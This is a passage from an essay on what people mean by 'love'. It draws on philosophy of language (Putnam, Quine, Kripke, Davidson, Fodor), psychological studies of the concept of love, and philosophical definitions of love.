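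Philosophers call views like Putnam's and Burge's externalist. Some philosophers reject externalism, and its supporters disagree about how much the arguments prove, though the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." In *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, Jacquette (2016) re-examined what Putnam's story proves and asked whether meaning depends on successfully referring to something or on trying to. McKinsey argues that Burge's case doesn't show that the meanings of all general words depend on the speaker's surroundings. "Love" is a good word for testing that objection.

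### Does love have a hidden nature, or experts?

Putnam believed that his account applied to most nouns, even "pencil". He argued that if pencils turned out to be living organisms with nerves and offspring, people would say that pencils are organisms, so "pencil" doesn't simply mean "a manufactured thing for writing with". He might have said similarly that people point to examples of love, and the word "love" applies to whatever has the same nature as those examples.

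Putnam allowed that the examples may have no single nature in common. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which feel the same but have different structures. If Earth had always had plenty of both H₂O and XYZ, there would be two kinds of water. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, have an underlying cause, but others are just clusters of symptoms. Where there is no common structure, Putnam thought, a thing belongs if it has enough of the superficial characteristics.

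Love could turn out to be like tuberculosis, like jade or like a cluster of symptoms. If it is a cluster, a person's conception of love has much of the importance that Putnam denied it. People have to decide which characteristics belong to the cluster and how many are enough for something to count as love, and people with different conceptions may decide differently.

Even if love has a hidden nature, people may not want to base their use of the word on it. Imagine that neuroscientists discover a brain state common to nearly everyone who claims to be in love. They then test a couple who have been devoted to each other for forty years, and find that neither has this brain state. A man whose ring fails a test for gold will usually accept that it was never gold, but the couple would more likely say that the scientists had discovered something other than love.

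People sometimes decide that what they took for love was only infatuation, so they don't treat every appearance of love as the real thing. But they usually change their minds because of more evidence of the same kind, such as how one partner behaved when the money ran out.

The word "same" raises a further difficulty. Putnam acknowledged that two samples are the same liquid if they share important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. In one context, "water" means the chemically pure substance, and in another it means what is in Lake Michigan, impurities included. This causes little trouble for chemists and sailors, but people often disagree about what is important in love. One person thinks desire is essential and counts a companionable marriage as friendship, while another thinks care is essential and counts it as a perfect example of love. They can't settle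 this by pointing to the couple and saying "whatever is like that", because they disagree about which similarities matter.

Putnam noted that some words, such as "chair", involve no division of linguistic labour, meaning that speakers don't rely on experts to apply them. "Love" seems closer to "chair" than to "gold". Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction at once, but few people would accept correction from a psychologist, a priest or a dictionary about whether they love their children.

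Common usage still limits what a speaker can mean by "love". If a man says he loves his neighbour and explains that he means he owes her money, he has got the word wrong, and he will probably accept this when someone tells him. Common usage also allows people with quite different conceptions of love to talk about the same marriages. To that extent, Burge's argument applies to "love". But a speaker can't defer to the community about a case that divides the community itself. The respondents to the smoking survey, for example, were evenly split over which puffs to count, so they had no common usage to consult.

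### Could the evidence ever settle it?

Putnam and Burge assumed that there is a fact about what a community means by a word, even if individuals get it wrong. The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted this. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, one of them says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever there is a rabbit, there is also a brief stage in a rabbit's life and a set of rabbit parts still attached to each other. Speakers would agree to "gavagai" on the same occasions whichever of these it referred to.

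Pointing won't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but would also have to translate the expression for "the same". The answer "yes" suggests whole rabbits if that expression means "is the same as", but fits rabbit parts just as well if it means "belongs to the same animal as". The linguist can always compensate for an odd translation of one expression by changing the translation of another.

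So far, this shows only that the evidence fits more than one translation. Quine drew a stronger conclusion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarises as the claim that nothing can ever settle which object a speaker refers to by "rabbit". This conclusion also depends on the premise that meaning consists of nothing beyond what people's behaviour could reveal in the circumstances. Someone who rejects that premise can accept that the evidence fits several translations and still believe that the speaker means whole rabbits.

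In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a similar problem within a single person's mind. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defined a rule, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are smaller than 57 and 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Answer by plus | Answer by quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
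| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Even if she had worked out the sum for every pair, her answers would fit both rules. If she had gone further, a sceptic could define another rule with a higher limit. The sceptic then asks what makes it true that she meant plus all along.

If she replies that she once told herself to count the two heaps together, the same doubt applies to "count", because she may have meant by it something that matches counting only for small heaps. If she replies that she has always been disposed to answer 125, that shows only what she would answer, not which answer would be correct given what she meant, since people are also disposed to make mistakes. Kripke presented this problem as Wittgenstein's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his reading as unorthodox because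 it raises a doubt about all meaning, public as well as private.

Nobody seriously expects an adult to mean quus by "plus", but two rules for using "love" that have always matched can easily differ in a new case. Suppose two friends have agreed about every marriage they have discussed. Then a neighbour's husband develops dementia and no longer recognises her, and she goes on visiting him every day. One friend says that she still loves him. The other says that she is loyal to a man who is no longer there. Their earlier agreement fits both ways of using the word, and neither way is as artificial as quus.

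Evidence can also fail to settle a single case. *Did He Love?* (Kronqvist, 2026) discusses the philosopher Lars Hertzberg's example of a widow who wonders whether her husband loved her. She remembers his patience and his joy in her company, but also his sarcasm and the times he seemed to forget she existed. Her trouble is deciding what to make of this evidence, not a lack of it. A tired look could mean that work had worn him out or that he had grown tired of her. Even finding "I love her" in his diary might not settle her doubt.

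Kronqvist compares Hertzberg's reflections with Quine's point that the same observations can support different theories, but argues that treating "he loved me" as a hypothesis awaiting proof is misleading. A committee of scientists could list ten criteria and call any relationship that met six of them love, but this would not answer the widow's question. Her children, who know the same facts, may have no doubt that he loved her, but it doesn't follow that they mean something different by the word. People who share a meaning can still disagree about a case, so such disagreement is poor evidence of different meanings.

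### Charity and shared practice

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, took up Quine's problem in the 1970s and argued that an interpreter has more guidance than Quine's rabbit example suggests. What people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe. Suppose a ketch, a kind of two-masted boat, sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". He may have misjudged the position of the second mast, which distinguishes a ketch from a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for ketches. You can't work out his meaning without assuming something about his beliefs. Davidson's principle of charity is to assume that speakers are mostly right and consistent by your own standards, and to choose the interpretation that makes them so.

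Davidson thought that interpretation had to begin with charity, the assumption that a speaker is mostly right, because we could not recognise someone who seemed wrong about nearly everything as a speaker with beliefs. People can therefore disagree about some things only if they agree about many others. Charity rules out many absurd translations but not all, and Davidson accepted that some choices would remain. He compared them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which state the same temperatures in different numbers.

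Davidson's argument for charity concerns a person's beliefs as a whole, so two people could agree about almost everything else and still differ about love. Charity is sensible advice for a couple. If a man tells his partner "I love you" and then forgets her birthday, she should probably look for an explanation before deciding that he means something unusual by the phrase. But charity may also hide a difference in meaning, since a listener who always interprets the speaker as right by the listener's own standards will rarely notice that they differ.

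In his own reply to the sceptic, Kripke conceded that no fact about the woman, taken by herself, makes it true that she means plus. But other people treat her as meaning plus as long as her answers agree with theirs, and they would correct her if she said that 68 and 57 make 5. This depends on people reacting alike. In a simpler example from Wittgenstein, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children will look where someone points, whereas cats react in all sorts of ways.

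A sceptic can object that the community has also worked out only finitely many sums, so its practice fits some other rule just as well. Defenders of shared practice have to answer that people need no further guarantee to add correctly. This is fairly persuasive for addition, since almost everyone who can add will continue in the same way. But practice gives "love" a definite use only as far as people agree. If half the village says that the neighbour still loves her husband and half says that she doesn't, the two friends can't work out from the village's practice how to continue.

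### Similar enough, but in what respect?

Perhaps the friends don't need to mean exactly the same thing. No two people have identical conceptions of love, yet people do communicate about it, so similar conceptions seem to be enough for communication. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this compromise failed.

Suppose each friend has ten beliefs about love, and they share eight. To count those eight, we must already be able to tell when two people have the same belief. Both friends may believe that love involves sacrifice, but if their concepts of sacrifice are only similar, they don't strictly share that belief. We must then work out how similar those concepts are by comparing their beliefs about sacrifice, which contain further concepts. Fodor concluded that similarity makes sense only if some concepts are identical across people. If people can share some concepts exactly, there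 is less reason to deny that they share the concept of love. In Fodor's view, a concept's content depends on how it is connected to things in the world, so people with different conceptions of a thing can have the same concept of it.

One reply is that similarity does require something to be the same, but not necessarily a concept. Two people can be similar in height without being the same height, because we can measure both in centimetres. Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind, looked for a comparable measure in the relations among a person's concepts. Suppose that for one friend the distance from love to friendship is 2, from friendship to duty 4, and from love to duty 5. For the other, the distances are 4, 8 and 10. Each distance is twice as large for the second friend, so the pattern is the same, and we can establish this without first finding a belief that the two friends share. Lewis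 and colleagues' comparison of languages also relied on distances between words.

But a matching pattern does not guarantee the same reference. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth have exactly the same pattern of ideas around "water" but refer to different liquids. So Fodor was right that similar conceptions are not enough, at least for words like "water". The proposal reported in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science avoids this problem by requiring the same reference as well as some shared conceptions.

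It still leaves open which conceptions have to match, and counting the differences won't settle that. The friends' two differences might be about what colour of roses to give or whether love permits affairs. Whether one is more serious than the other depends on our purpose in comparing their ideas of love.

### Which kind of sharing do the arguments support?

These arguments make it hard to defend "same conception" as the standard. The beetle argument undermines the strictest version, in which two people must have matching private ideas. The elm and arthritis examples show that people can talk about the same thing while believing quite different things about it. Davidson and Fodor also allow that people who share a meaning can disagree. The similarity view keeps a weaker version of the standard, but which similarities count depends on the purpose of the comparison.

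Putnam, Burge and Fodor support the view that two people mean the same thing by a word if they use it to refer to the same thing. This standard works well for "gold" and "arthritis", because we can test the metal or ask a doctor. It also works for "love" in the many cases on which common usage agrees. But it doesn't settle whether the two friends mean the same thing, unless love has a hidden nature that they would both accept as decisive. If it has none, their different conceptions may make the word refer to different things, at least in borderline cases. Quine would add that reference is fixed only relative to a way of translating one person's words into another's.

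Wittgenstein's emphasis on use, and the reply to Kripke that appeals to shared practice, fit best with the view that people share a meaning when they agree enough for the purpose at hand. By that standard, the friends share a meaning when they gossip about the neighbour, since each can tell what the other is claiming about her, though they might not agree enough for a marriage vow.

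## What do people mean by "love"?

The two friends disagreed about the neighbour who keeps visiting her husband, but they had agreed about every marriage before that. Psychologists have studied what such agreement consists of by asking people to list the features of love, rate examples of it, or say what makes a person feel loved. The answers show how much of the concept the friends are likely to share, but they don't establish who is right about the neighbour.

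### The features people list

In her 1986 thesis, *Prototype analysis of the concepts of love and commitment*, Beverley Fehr asked people to list the features of love, commitment or both. Another group then rated how well each feature characterized the concept. The raters agreed with one another and tended to give high ratings to the features that many people had listed.

Trust, caring and intimacy were the most central features of love, according to a summary by the psychologist Barbara Gawda in *The Structure of the Concepts Related to Love Spectrum* (2019). Sexual passion, a fast heartbeat and staring at the other person were less central.

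Fehr found that these ratings also predicted how people remembered and judged the features of love. People who had read some of the features later tended to "remember" central features that she had not shown them, but not peripheral ones. They found it peculiar to put "sort of" before a central feature but natural before a peripheral one. When Fehr gave people a series of relationships that ranged from less to more loving, they thought the central features applied more to the more loving ones, while the peripheral features followed no clear pattern. People also thought that violating a central feature damaged love more than violating a peripheral one.

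Fehr took these results to support the theory that people organise a concept such as love around a prototype, a list of typical features, none of them compulsory. In the older, classical theory, a concept has a definition, which sets conditions that every case meets and nothing else does. "Triangle" has such a definition, but "love" apparently does not. Trust is as central a feature of love as any, yet a mother whose son steals from her can love him without trusting him at all.

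In *The Concept of Love Viewed From a Prototype Perspective*, Fehr and Russell (1991) tested the idea that broad concepts such as fruit and vehicle have prototypes, while more specific ones such as apple and truck have strict definitions. Love seemed a good test because it is a kind of emotion, much as an apple is a kind of fruit. In six studies, they found that people reliably ranked kinds of love from better to poorer examples, and that the border between love and neighbouring experiences was fuzzy.

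People rate some kinds of love as better examples of love than others, but this doesn't show that love has no simple definition. People can rate how typical something is even when a strict definition decides whether it belongs. In 1983, the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman showed that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of odd numbers than others, even though everyone in such a study can state the definition and all odd numbers meet it equally well.

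The fuzzy border is better evidence, because the border between odd and even numbers isn't fuzzy. Psychologists had also tried and failed to give love a classical definition. A definition that nobody has managed to state might still exist, but speakers can't be consulting it when they use the word. Fehr concluded that people can use the concept in an orderly and predictable way without being able to define it.

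The features people call central depend on which kind of love they have in mind. Regan, Kocan and Whitlock (1998) repeated the exercise for "romantic love" in *Ain't love grand! A prototype analysis of the concept of romantic love*, and sexual desire joined trust and honesty among the central features. Fehr (1994) found in *Prototype-Based Assessment of Laypeople's Views of Love* that people considered friendship and family love closest to their own view of love, and passionate love, infatuation and puppy love furthest from it. Two people could therefore argue about whether sex is essential to love because one is thinking of love in general and the other of romance, and adding the word "romantic" might end the argument.

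People can also agree that love has a certain feature but mean different things by the word for that feature. Fehr's raters considered respect central to love, as *Respect in close relationships* (Frei, 2002) notes, but the few researchers who had written about respect in close relationships had no settled view of what it was. One discussed respect for characteristics a person admires in someone else, and another distinguished respect for a person as such from respect for that person's achievements. Locke's remedy has the same difficulty here, because the words used to explain "love" need explaining too.

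### What makes people feel loved?

Asking about particular situations avoids some of this difficulty. For *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?*, Oravecz, Muth and Vandekerckhove (2016) used earlier research and suggestions from the public to draw up 53 statements beginning "Most people feel loved when". They recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer "true", "false" or "don't know" to each statement.

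Oravecz and colleagues looked for a consensus using a method called cultural consensus theory, rather than by counting answers, which would give a guess the same weight as a considered judgement. A teacher who had lost the answer key to a true-or-false test could use the same method to reconstruct it. Students who know the material will tend to agree with each other across the test, while students who are guessing will agree with nobody in particular. The teacher can therefore use the pattern of agreement to work out which students know the material, and give their answers more weight in working out the key.

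The researchers assumed that every statement has one consensus answer, which a respondent either knows or doesn't. The chance of knowing it depends on the person's ability, θ, and the statement's difficulty, δ:

chance of knowing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a respondent's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance that they know the answer is one half. A respondent who doesn't know the answer either guesses or chooses "don't know". People differ in how readily they guess and in how often they guess "true".

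The average ability was 0.43 and the average difficulty was close to 0, so an average person facing an average statement had about a 61% chance of knowing the consensus. On average, someone who didn't know would guess 85% of the time and say "true" in 47% of those guesses. If the consensus answer is "true", the average person will therefore say "true" with a probability of 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.85 × 0.47, or about 77%. If it is "false", the probability of saying "true" is 0.39 × 0.85 × 0.47, or about 16%. Oravecz and colleagues estimated the consensus, the abilities, the difficulties and the guessing habits together from the actual answers.

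| Most people feel loved when… | "True", as a share of true and false answers | Estimated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| someone cares for them | 97% | True |
| their pets are happy to see them | 97% | True |
| someone supports them without expecting anything in return | 94% | True |
| someone is sexually attracted to them | 62% | True |
| they attend a religious ceremony | 51% | True |
| they feel close to nature | 46% | False, but very uncertain |
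| someone wants to know where they are at all times | 44% | False |
| someone is polite to them | 38% | False, but uncertain |

Compliments, gifts and acts of kindness also came out as "true". Almost nobody disagreed about care or unconditional support. But 44% thought most people feel loved when someone always wants to know where they are. The others presumably regarded this as intrusive. A wife whose husband texts her every hour to ask where she is may think he is checking up on her, even if he thinks he is expressing love.

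People also differed widely in how well they knew the consensus. For a statement of average difficulty, someone one standard deviation above the average ability had about an 87% chance of knowing the answer, and someone one standard deviation below it had about a 26% chance. When unsure, women and people in relationships were more likely to guess "true". People in larger households knew the consensus less well but were more willing to guess. Oravecz and colleagues present these links mainly to demonstrate their method, so the links are tentative.

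The statement about a religious ceremony shows a weakness in the approach. Respondents were almost evenly divided, yet the analysis classified it as "true" with high confidence, most likely because the people who answered "true" also tended to know the consensus on other statements. This is reasonable if the other half were mistaken about what most people feel, but less reasonable if religious and non-religious people feel loved in different situations, because a single answer key treats that difference as ignorance on one side.

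Oravecz and colleagues checked whether one answer key was enough for all respondents by measuring how closely each respondent's answers matched every other respondent's, and they found one dominant pattern. This is fairly good evidence for a broad consensus, even if it doesn't justify the key's answer to every statement. But respondents were judging what makes "most people" feel loved, which partly tests their knowledge of others. Someone who dislikes compliments could still have answered the statement about compliments correctly.

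### Sternberg's three components

A list of features or situations leaves open how they fit together. The American psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed in his triangular theory that love has three components: intimacy, passion and commitment. Textbook examples in Macmillan's *Components of Love* include openness and support for intimacy, euphoria and butterflies in the stomach for passion, and loyalty and putting the other person first for commitment. Each component can be present or absent, which allows eight combinations. One has none of the three, and a table published by Macmillan gives Sternberg's names for the others:

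| Components present | Sternberg's name |
|---|---|
| Intimacy only | Liking |
| Passion only | Infatuation |
| Commitment only | Empty love |
| Intimacy and passion | Romantic love |
| Intimacy and commitment | Companionate love |
| Passion and commitment | Fatuous love |
| All three | Consummate love |

These names are partly Sternberg's own inventions and needn't match everyday usage. The husband who sat by his wife's hospital bed purely from duty has commitment without intimacy or passion, which Sternberg calls "empty love". His wife concluded that he had never loved her. She and Sternberg could agree on every fact about the marriage and still describe it differently, because Sternberg uses "love" as a technical term that covers cases she would exclude.

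Gawda's word-listing study allows a comparison between the theory and ordinary speech. She gave 340 Polish speakers one minute each to name words for liking, infatuation and love. One participant's list ran from happiness and joy through wedding, bride and flowers to rings, heart and forever. Judges then counted the words that expressed each component. They could also count a word under other headings, such as beauty or friendship. The averages for the three components were:

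| Kind of word | Liking | Infatuation | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passion | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Intimacy | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Commitment | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

People used intimacy words most often for liking and passion words most often for infatuation, which partly fits the theory. But the theory defines liking as intimacy alone and infatuation as passion alone, and people's lists were much more mixed. Apparently, people ordinarily think of infatuation as including some closeness.

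When Gawda analysed which kinds of words for love went together, she found three clusters much like Sternberg's components. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the judges had already sorted the words under Sternberg's headings to count them. Gawda also suggests that people may doubt whether love lasts, because words for short durations fell into the same cluster as intimacy. But hardly anyone produced such words for love, and the average score was 1.02 on a scale where 1 meant none.

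Participants also varied widely around these averages. At least a quarter listed no more than one commitment word for love, while another quarter listed eight or more. Some of this variation seems to come from their own lives. Those who reported more intimacy with a partner on Sternberg's questionnaire also listed more intimacy words for love, with a correlation of 0.71. For commitment, the correlation was 0.64. People asked to think of words for love may well think first of their partner. The lists are still good evidence about people's conceptions of love, but someone who lists different words after starting a new relationship doesn't necessarily mean something different by "love".

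### The same questionnaire in 25 countries

Sorokowski and colleagues also tested Sternberg's questionnaire on a much larger group in *Universality of the Triangular Theory of Love* (2021). They gave translated versions to more than 11,000 people and analysed the answers of the 7,332 who met their criteria. The participants came from 25 countries on every inhabited continent.

The researchers wanted to know whether the questionnaire measures the same three things everywhere. The standard method treats a person's answer to a question as the sum of a starting level, a weight multiplied by the strength of the component behind the question, and chance variation. For the statement "I can tell my partner anything", the component might be intimacy. The first test, for configural invariance, checks whether the same statements belong with the same components in every country. The second, for metric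 invariance, checks whether the weights are also equal, so that the same increase in intimacy raises agreement with the statement by the same amount. The third, for scalar invariance, checks whether the starting levels are also equal. Scalar invariance would fail if, for example, everybody in one country praised their partners a little more than they felt, out of good manners.

Sorokowski and colleagues report that the questionnaire passed all three tests. They also found that the levels of the components varied with relationship length as the theory predicts. Both findings support the view that feelings towards a partner have a similar structure in very different places.

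The word "love" could still mean different things in those places. The questionnaire could measure intimacy, passion and commitment equally well in two countries even if people in one used their word for love only for romance and people in the other also used it for friends and cousins. Its statements are about a partner, so the answers can't show whether the word extends to anyone else. They also don't show which combination of the three components a speaker requires before calling something love.

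### When love shares a word with pity

Dictionaries are more direct evidence of what words cover. Spanish speakers, for example, can use *querer* for both wanting and loving. Linguists call this colexification, the use of one word for two concepts that other languages keep apart. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, used colexification to compare emotion words in 2,474 languages. For each language family, they built a network that links two emotions if some languages in the family use one word for both.

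The networks differed considerably between language families, and families from neighbouring regions tended to have more similar ones. In some Austronesian languages, a family spoken across much of the Pacific and island South-East Asia, one word covers both love and pity, so the two feelings may be closer together for their speakers than for English speakers. In all the families, however, the main distinctions were between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and between emotions that rouse the body and those that don't.

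Using one word for two things doesn't prove that speakers think of them as the same. English speakers use "funny" for both jokes and strange smells, and rarely confuse the two. The networks are evidence that people in many places have found two emotions related, but weaker evidence that any one speaker can't tell them apart.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka tried to define exactly what each emotion word means. She objected to using English words such as "anger" or "love" to describe the emotions of people who speak other languages, because those words carry English distinctions. She proposed definitions that use only a few dozen basic terms, such as "good", "want", "feel" and "think", which she believed have equivalents in every language. Gawda drew on Wierzbicka's view that language gives access to people's concepts, but used word lists instead of definitions.

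A simplified definition of love for a person, in this style, might be: "I think about this person often. I want good things to happen to this person. I want to be with this person. When I think this, I feel something good." The definition of a word that also covers pity would need a line like "something bad has happened to this person". A translator can learn more from comparing the two definitions than from a note that the words are "roughly equivalent".

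Fehr's results suggest that love has no fixed list of conditions, but Wierzbicka argued that it can still be defined. Her definitions of emotions usually describe the thoughts of someone in a typical case, and then say that a person with the emotion feels as someone with those thoughts would feel. The person needn't have the thoughts, so the definition can allow for unusual cases. But it leaves open how similar the feeling must be. The neighbour may want to be with her husband, and want good things for him, while feeling mostly exhaustion. The two friends could accept the definition word for word and still disagree about whether she loves him.

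### Six kinds of love in the brain

Brain activity may distinguish love from other things more clearly than dictionaries do. In *Six types of loves differentially recruit reward and social cognition brain areas*, Rinne, Lahnakoski and colleagues (2024) scanned 55 Finnish-speaking adults who all had a partner and at least one child. The participants listened to short stories about love for a partner, a child, a friend, a stranger, a pet or nature, and to neutral stories, such as one about an ordinary bus ride. In one love story, the listener is doing laundry with a partner and suddenly remembers what a lovely person the partner is. Each love story ended by telling the participants that they felt love, and they then had ten seconds to immerse themselves in the feeling.

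Compared with the neutral stories, love for partners, children and friends produced more widespread activity in brain areas associated with reward than love for strangers did. All four kinds of love for people engaged areas associated with thinking about other people's minds. Love of nature engaged fewer of these areas, but it also engaged an area that earlier researchers had linked to looking at landscapes. Love for pets looked more like love for people in participants who owned a pet than in those who didn't.

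The participants' own ratings followed a similar order. Love for strangers fit their idea of love least. They rated the feeling from the nature stories as equally different from romantic love and from the neutral feeling, and slightly more different from parental love. Rinne and colleagues conclude that kinds of love lie on a "fuzzy" continuum, with romantic and parental love as the prototypes and the others resembling them to varying degrees.

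This fits the prototype studies, but the scans don't add much independent evidence about the word. The researchers had decided in advance which six things to call love, and the stories described what the participants felt as love. The stories also differed in other ways. In every story about a stranger, the listener helped someone and received thanks, and Rinne and colleagues acknowledge that critics might call the resulting feeling compassion or altruism. The scans can't settle whether that feeling is love. If the brain responds similarly to compassion and to love for a friend, one person can take this as a reason to count compassion as love, while another can say that two different feelings have something in common.

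If a brain scan showed less activity in reward areas for the sea than for a spouse, that would not show that someone who says "I love the sea" is misusing the word. Whether a weaker or different response still counts as love depends on how people use "love". Brain-imaging studies can help explain why people extend the word from their children to their friends and dogs, since the underlying responses overlap. But the main results of these studies are group averages, and to find out whether two people extend the word equally far, researchers would have to compare individuals' judgements about the same cases.

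### Clear cases and borderline cases

People agree much more about central cases of love than about borderline ones. In one survey, 97% of respondents said that people feel loved when someone cares for them. Martí and colleagues found clear differences between people when they asked about borderline cases for words including "love". Surveys about the same word can therefore show near-unanimity or division, depending on which cases their designers choose.

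Agreement about love's central features still gives a listener some idea of what to expect. Someone who hears "I love you" can reasonably assume that the speaker cares about them, and has grounds for complaint if the speaker doesn't, but can't safely assume that the speaker feels desire or would welcome hourly messages. Even the agreed features leave much undecided. Two people who both think that love requires commitment may disagree about whether it requires staying with someone who no longer recognises them.

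## Why do definitions of contested concepts fail to win agreement?

Philosophers have offered many definitions of love. *The Syndrome of Love* (Stringer, 2021) lists theories on which love is a feeling, a set of desires, a way of seeing someone, a structure of the will, an attachment or a disposition. Stringer finds all of them plausible, so his list would give the two friends who disagree about the neighbour little help in choosing a definition to settle their argument.

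### Definitions and counterexamples

A strict definition, like that of "triangle", gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Being a mother, for example, is necessary for being a grandmother but not sufficient, since many mothers have no grandchildren.

Critics can challenge a definition that sets conditions for love by describing something that meets the conditions but isn't love, or a case of love that doesn't meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) sorts the main theories into four types, but warns that many theories combine ideas from several. All four types concern love for particular people, not love of things such as chocolate.

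On the union view, love is the formation of a "we", or the desire to form one. Robert Nozick thought that lovers pool their well-being and give up some rights to decide things alone. He even thought that one of them could leave the reading of an interesting text to the other, because only one of the couple needs to read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Love* objects that a husband and wife don't both learn about love as union just because she leaves the reading of Nozick's book to him.

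Self-sacrifice is a more serious counterexample to Roger Scruton's view that love exists only when two people have overcome all distinction between their interests. A man who turns down a job abroad so that his wife can stay near her dying father seems to put her interests before his own, but on Scruton's view he has no interests of his own to give up. Marilyn Friedman replies that lovers form something like a federation, acting together for many purposes while remaining two people. This allows for the sacrifice, but business partners also act together for many purposes, so the definition needs something more to distinguish love.

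Robust concern theorists think the missing element is care. They define love as caring about someone for that person's own sake. Harry Frankfurt placed this care in the will, meaning the stable motives that guide what people do, rather than in their feelings or opinions. By his account, the husband who sat by his wife's hospital bed could love her without feeling tenderness. He would fail Frankfurt's test only if he acted out of duty and not for her sake.

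J. David Velleman objects to defining love in terms of desires, because you can love a troublesome relative without wanting to be with them or help them. Defenders of the definition reply that you do want to help, but want more strongly to keep away. In *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, Bagley cites a counterexample from Troy Jollimore in which concern is present but love seems absent. A man cares deeply and involuntarily about a 1959 baseball card for its own sake, although he sees nothing about it that gives him a reason to care. Bagley thinks this looks more like a compulsive tic than love.

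Frankfurt has an answer, because he thought that love neither needs nor allows reasons. If some general quality gave him a reason to love his children, it would give him an equal reason to love any other child who had it. His followers can therefore accept that the man loves his card, though many people would rather reject the theory.

Other philosophers define love as a way of valuing someone. Velleman defines it as a response to a person's dignity, the worth that Kant thought people have as rational beings. This response consists in lowering one's emotional defences against that person. Love for a dog is an obvious counterexample. Dogs lack dignity in Kant's sense, so Velleman's view implies that people who say they love their dogs are confused.

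Niko Kolodny raised a different problem for Velleman. If you woke up one day to find that your child meant nothing to you, although neither of you had changed, something would seem to have gone wrong with you. The child's dignity doesn't explain why you should go on loving them, because everyone has dignity and it can't require you to love everyone. Kieran Setiya, who holds a view like Velleman's, concedes that relationships may provide additional reasons for love.

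Kolodny argues that to love someone is to treat your relationship with them as a reason for special concern and emotional vulnerability. Critics object that people also love those with whom they have no such relationship. Kolodny replies that unrequited love is only attraction. Bagley offers Alcibiades in Plato's *Symposium* as a counterexample. Alcibiades longs for Socrates to know him and feels shame before nobody else, which seems to be much more than attraction.

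Finally, some theorists treat love as an emotion. An emotion involves seeing its object in a certain way, as fear involves seeing something as dangerous, so they have to say how a lover sees the beloved. One proposal is "as worthwhile", but that fits admiration and respect equally well. Annette Baier and others therefore describe love as a pattern of connected emotions over time, including hurt at the other's indifference and tender amusement at the other's embarrassment. But a man with severe depression may lose that whole pattern for months and apparently still love his wife. Defenders can reply that the couple's longer history determines whether he loves her, but they then have to say which histories count as histories of love.

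### "That isn't real love"

Several of these replies save the definition by denying that the counterexample is a case of love, but no case could ever count against a definition defended this way. *Prolegomena to the Study of Love* (2023) gives the example of Liz, who stops loving Brian when he becomes an obnoxious vegetarian. Someone who believes that love by its nature never ends will tell Liz that she never loved him, however much she insists that she did.

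The same article points out that one sentence about love can make different kinds of claim. Suppose someone says that nobody loves a person who doesn't love them back. This may be a claim about the concept, which would make "unrequited love" a contradiction, like "round square". It may be a claim about human nature, which researchers could test by studying people in love. Or it may be advice about whom one ought to love. Statistics on unrequited love would count against the claim about human nature but not against the advice. Researchers testing the claim about human nature also need some prior idea of what "love" means to identify who is in love, so they can't discover the meaning from their results alone.

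The moral and conceptual claims are especially hard to separate. The narrator of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, who abuses a girl, insists that he loved her. *Prolegomena to the Study of Love* argues that his brutality is enough to disqualify him as a lover, and that he also lacked any wish for her to flourish. Another reader might say that he loved her in a terrible way. That reader can agree completely with the paper about what he did and how wrong it was, but disagree about whether love is good by definition. Stringer reports that philosophers dispute this too.

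### One word for several kinds of love

Philosophers may be wrong to look for conditions that every case of love meets. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked readers to consider what board games, card games, ball games and children's games have in common. Not all of them involve competition, since a child throwing a ball at a wall has no opponent, and some need only luck rather than skill. He found no feature that they all share, but many overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances because build, eye colour and temperament recur among members of a family in the same way.

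The cases we call love may be linked by overlapping similarities, with no one feature common to all of them. A long marriage may share care with a parent's love and desire with a teenager's crush, though the parent's love and the crush have little in common. This fits the finding that people treat love's typical features as optional. But everything resembles everything else in some respect, so resemblance alone can't settle what counts as love. Jealous obsession has a good deal in common with romantic love, and somebody still has to decide whether to call it love.

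Stringer believes that love has a common core, which he calls "affectionate loyalty", and that it takes different forms depending on its object. Before defending this theory, he chooses the cases it must cover. They include love for partners, cranky grandfathers, pets, countries and a child's special blanket, but not for pizza, which he thinks people merely like very much. These choices are reasonable, but someone who excludes countries or includes pizza will test theories against different cases and may find a different core or none.

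Bagley argues that the rival theories are mostly not rivals at all, because they describe different kinds of love. He distinguishes five, each a response to something different:

| Kind of love | What it responds to | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Agapic love | A person's humanity | Everyone is special, as teachers tell children in preschool |
| Loving attachment | A shared history | Parents enjoy the school recital because their child is in it |
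| Reactive love | Reasons for gratitude, admiration and trust | Marianne feels "strong esteem and lively friendship" for Colonel Brandon in *Sense and Sensibility* |
| Aesthetic love | Beauty, including beauty of character | Willoughby measures every other woman against Marianne |
| Aspirational love | Values that two people work out together | Partners develop their ideals as jazz musicians develop a theme |

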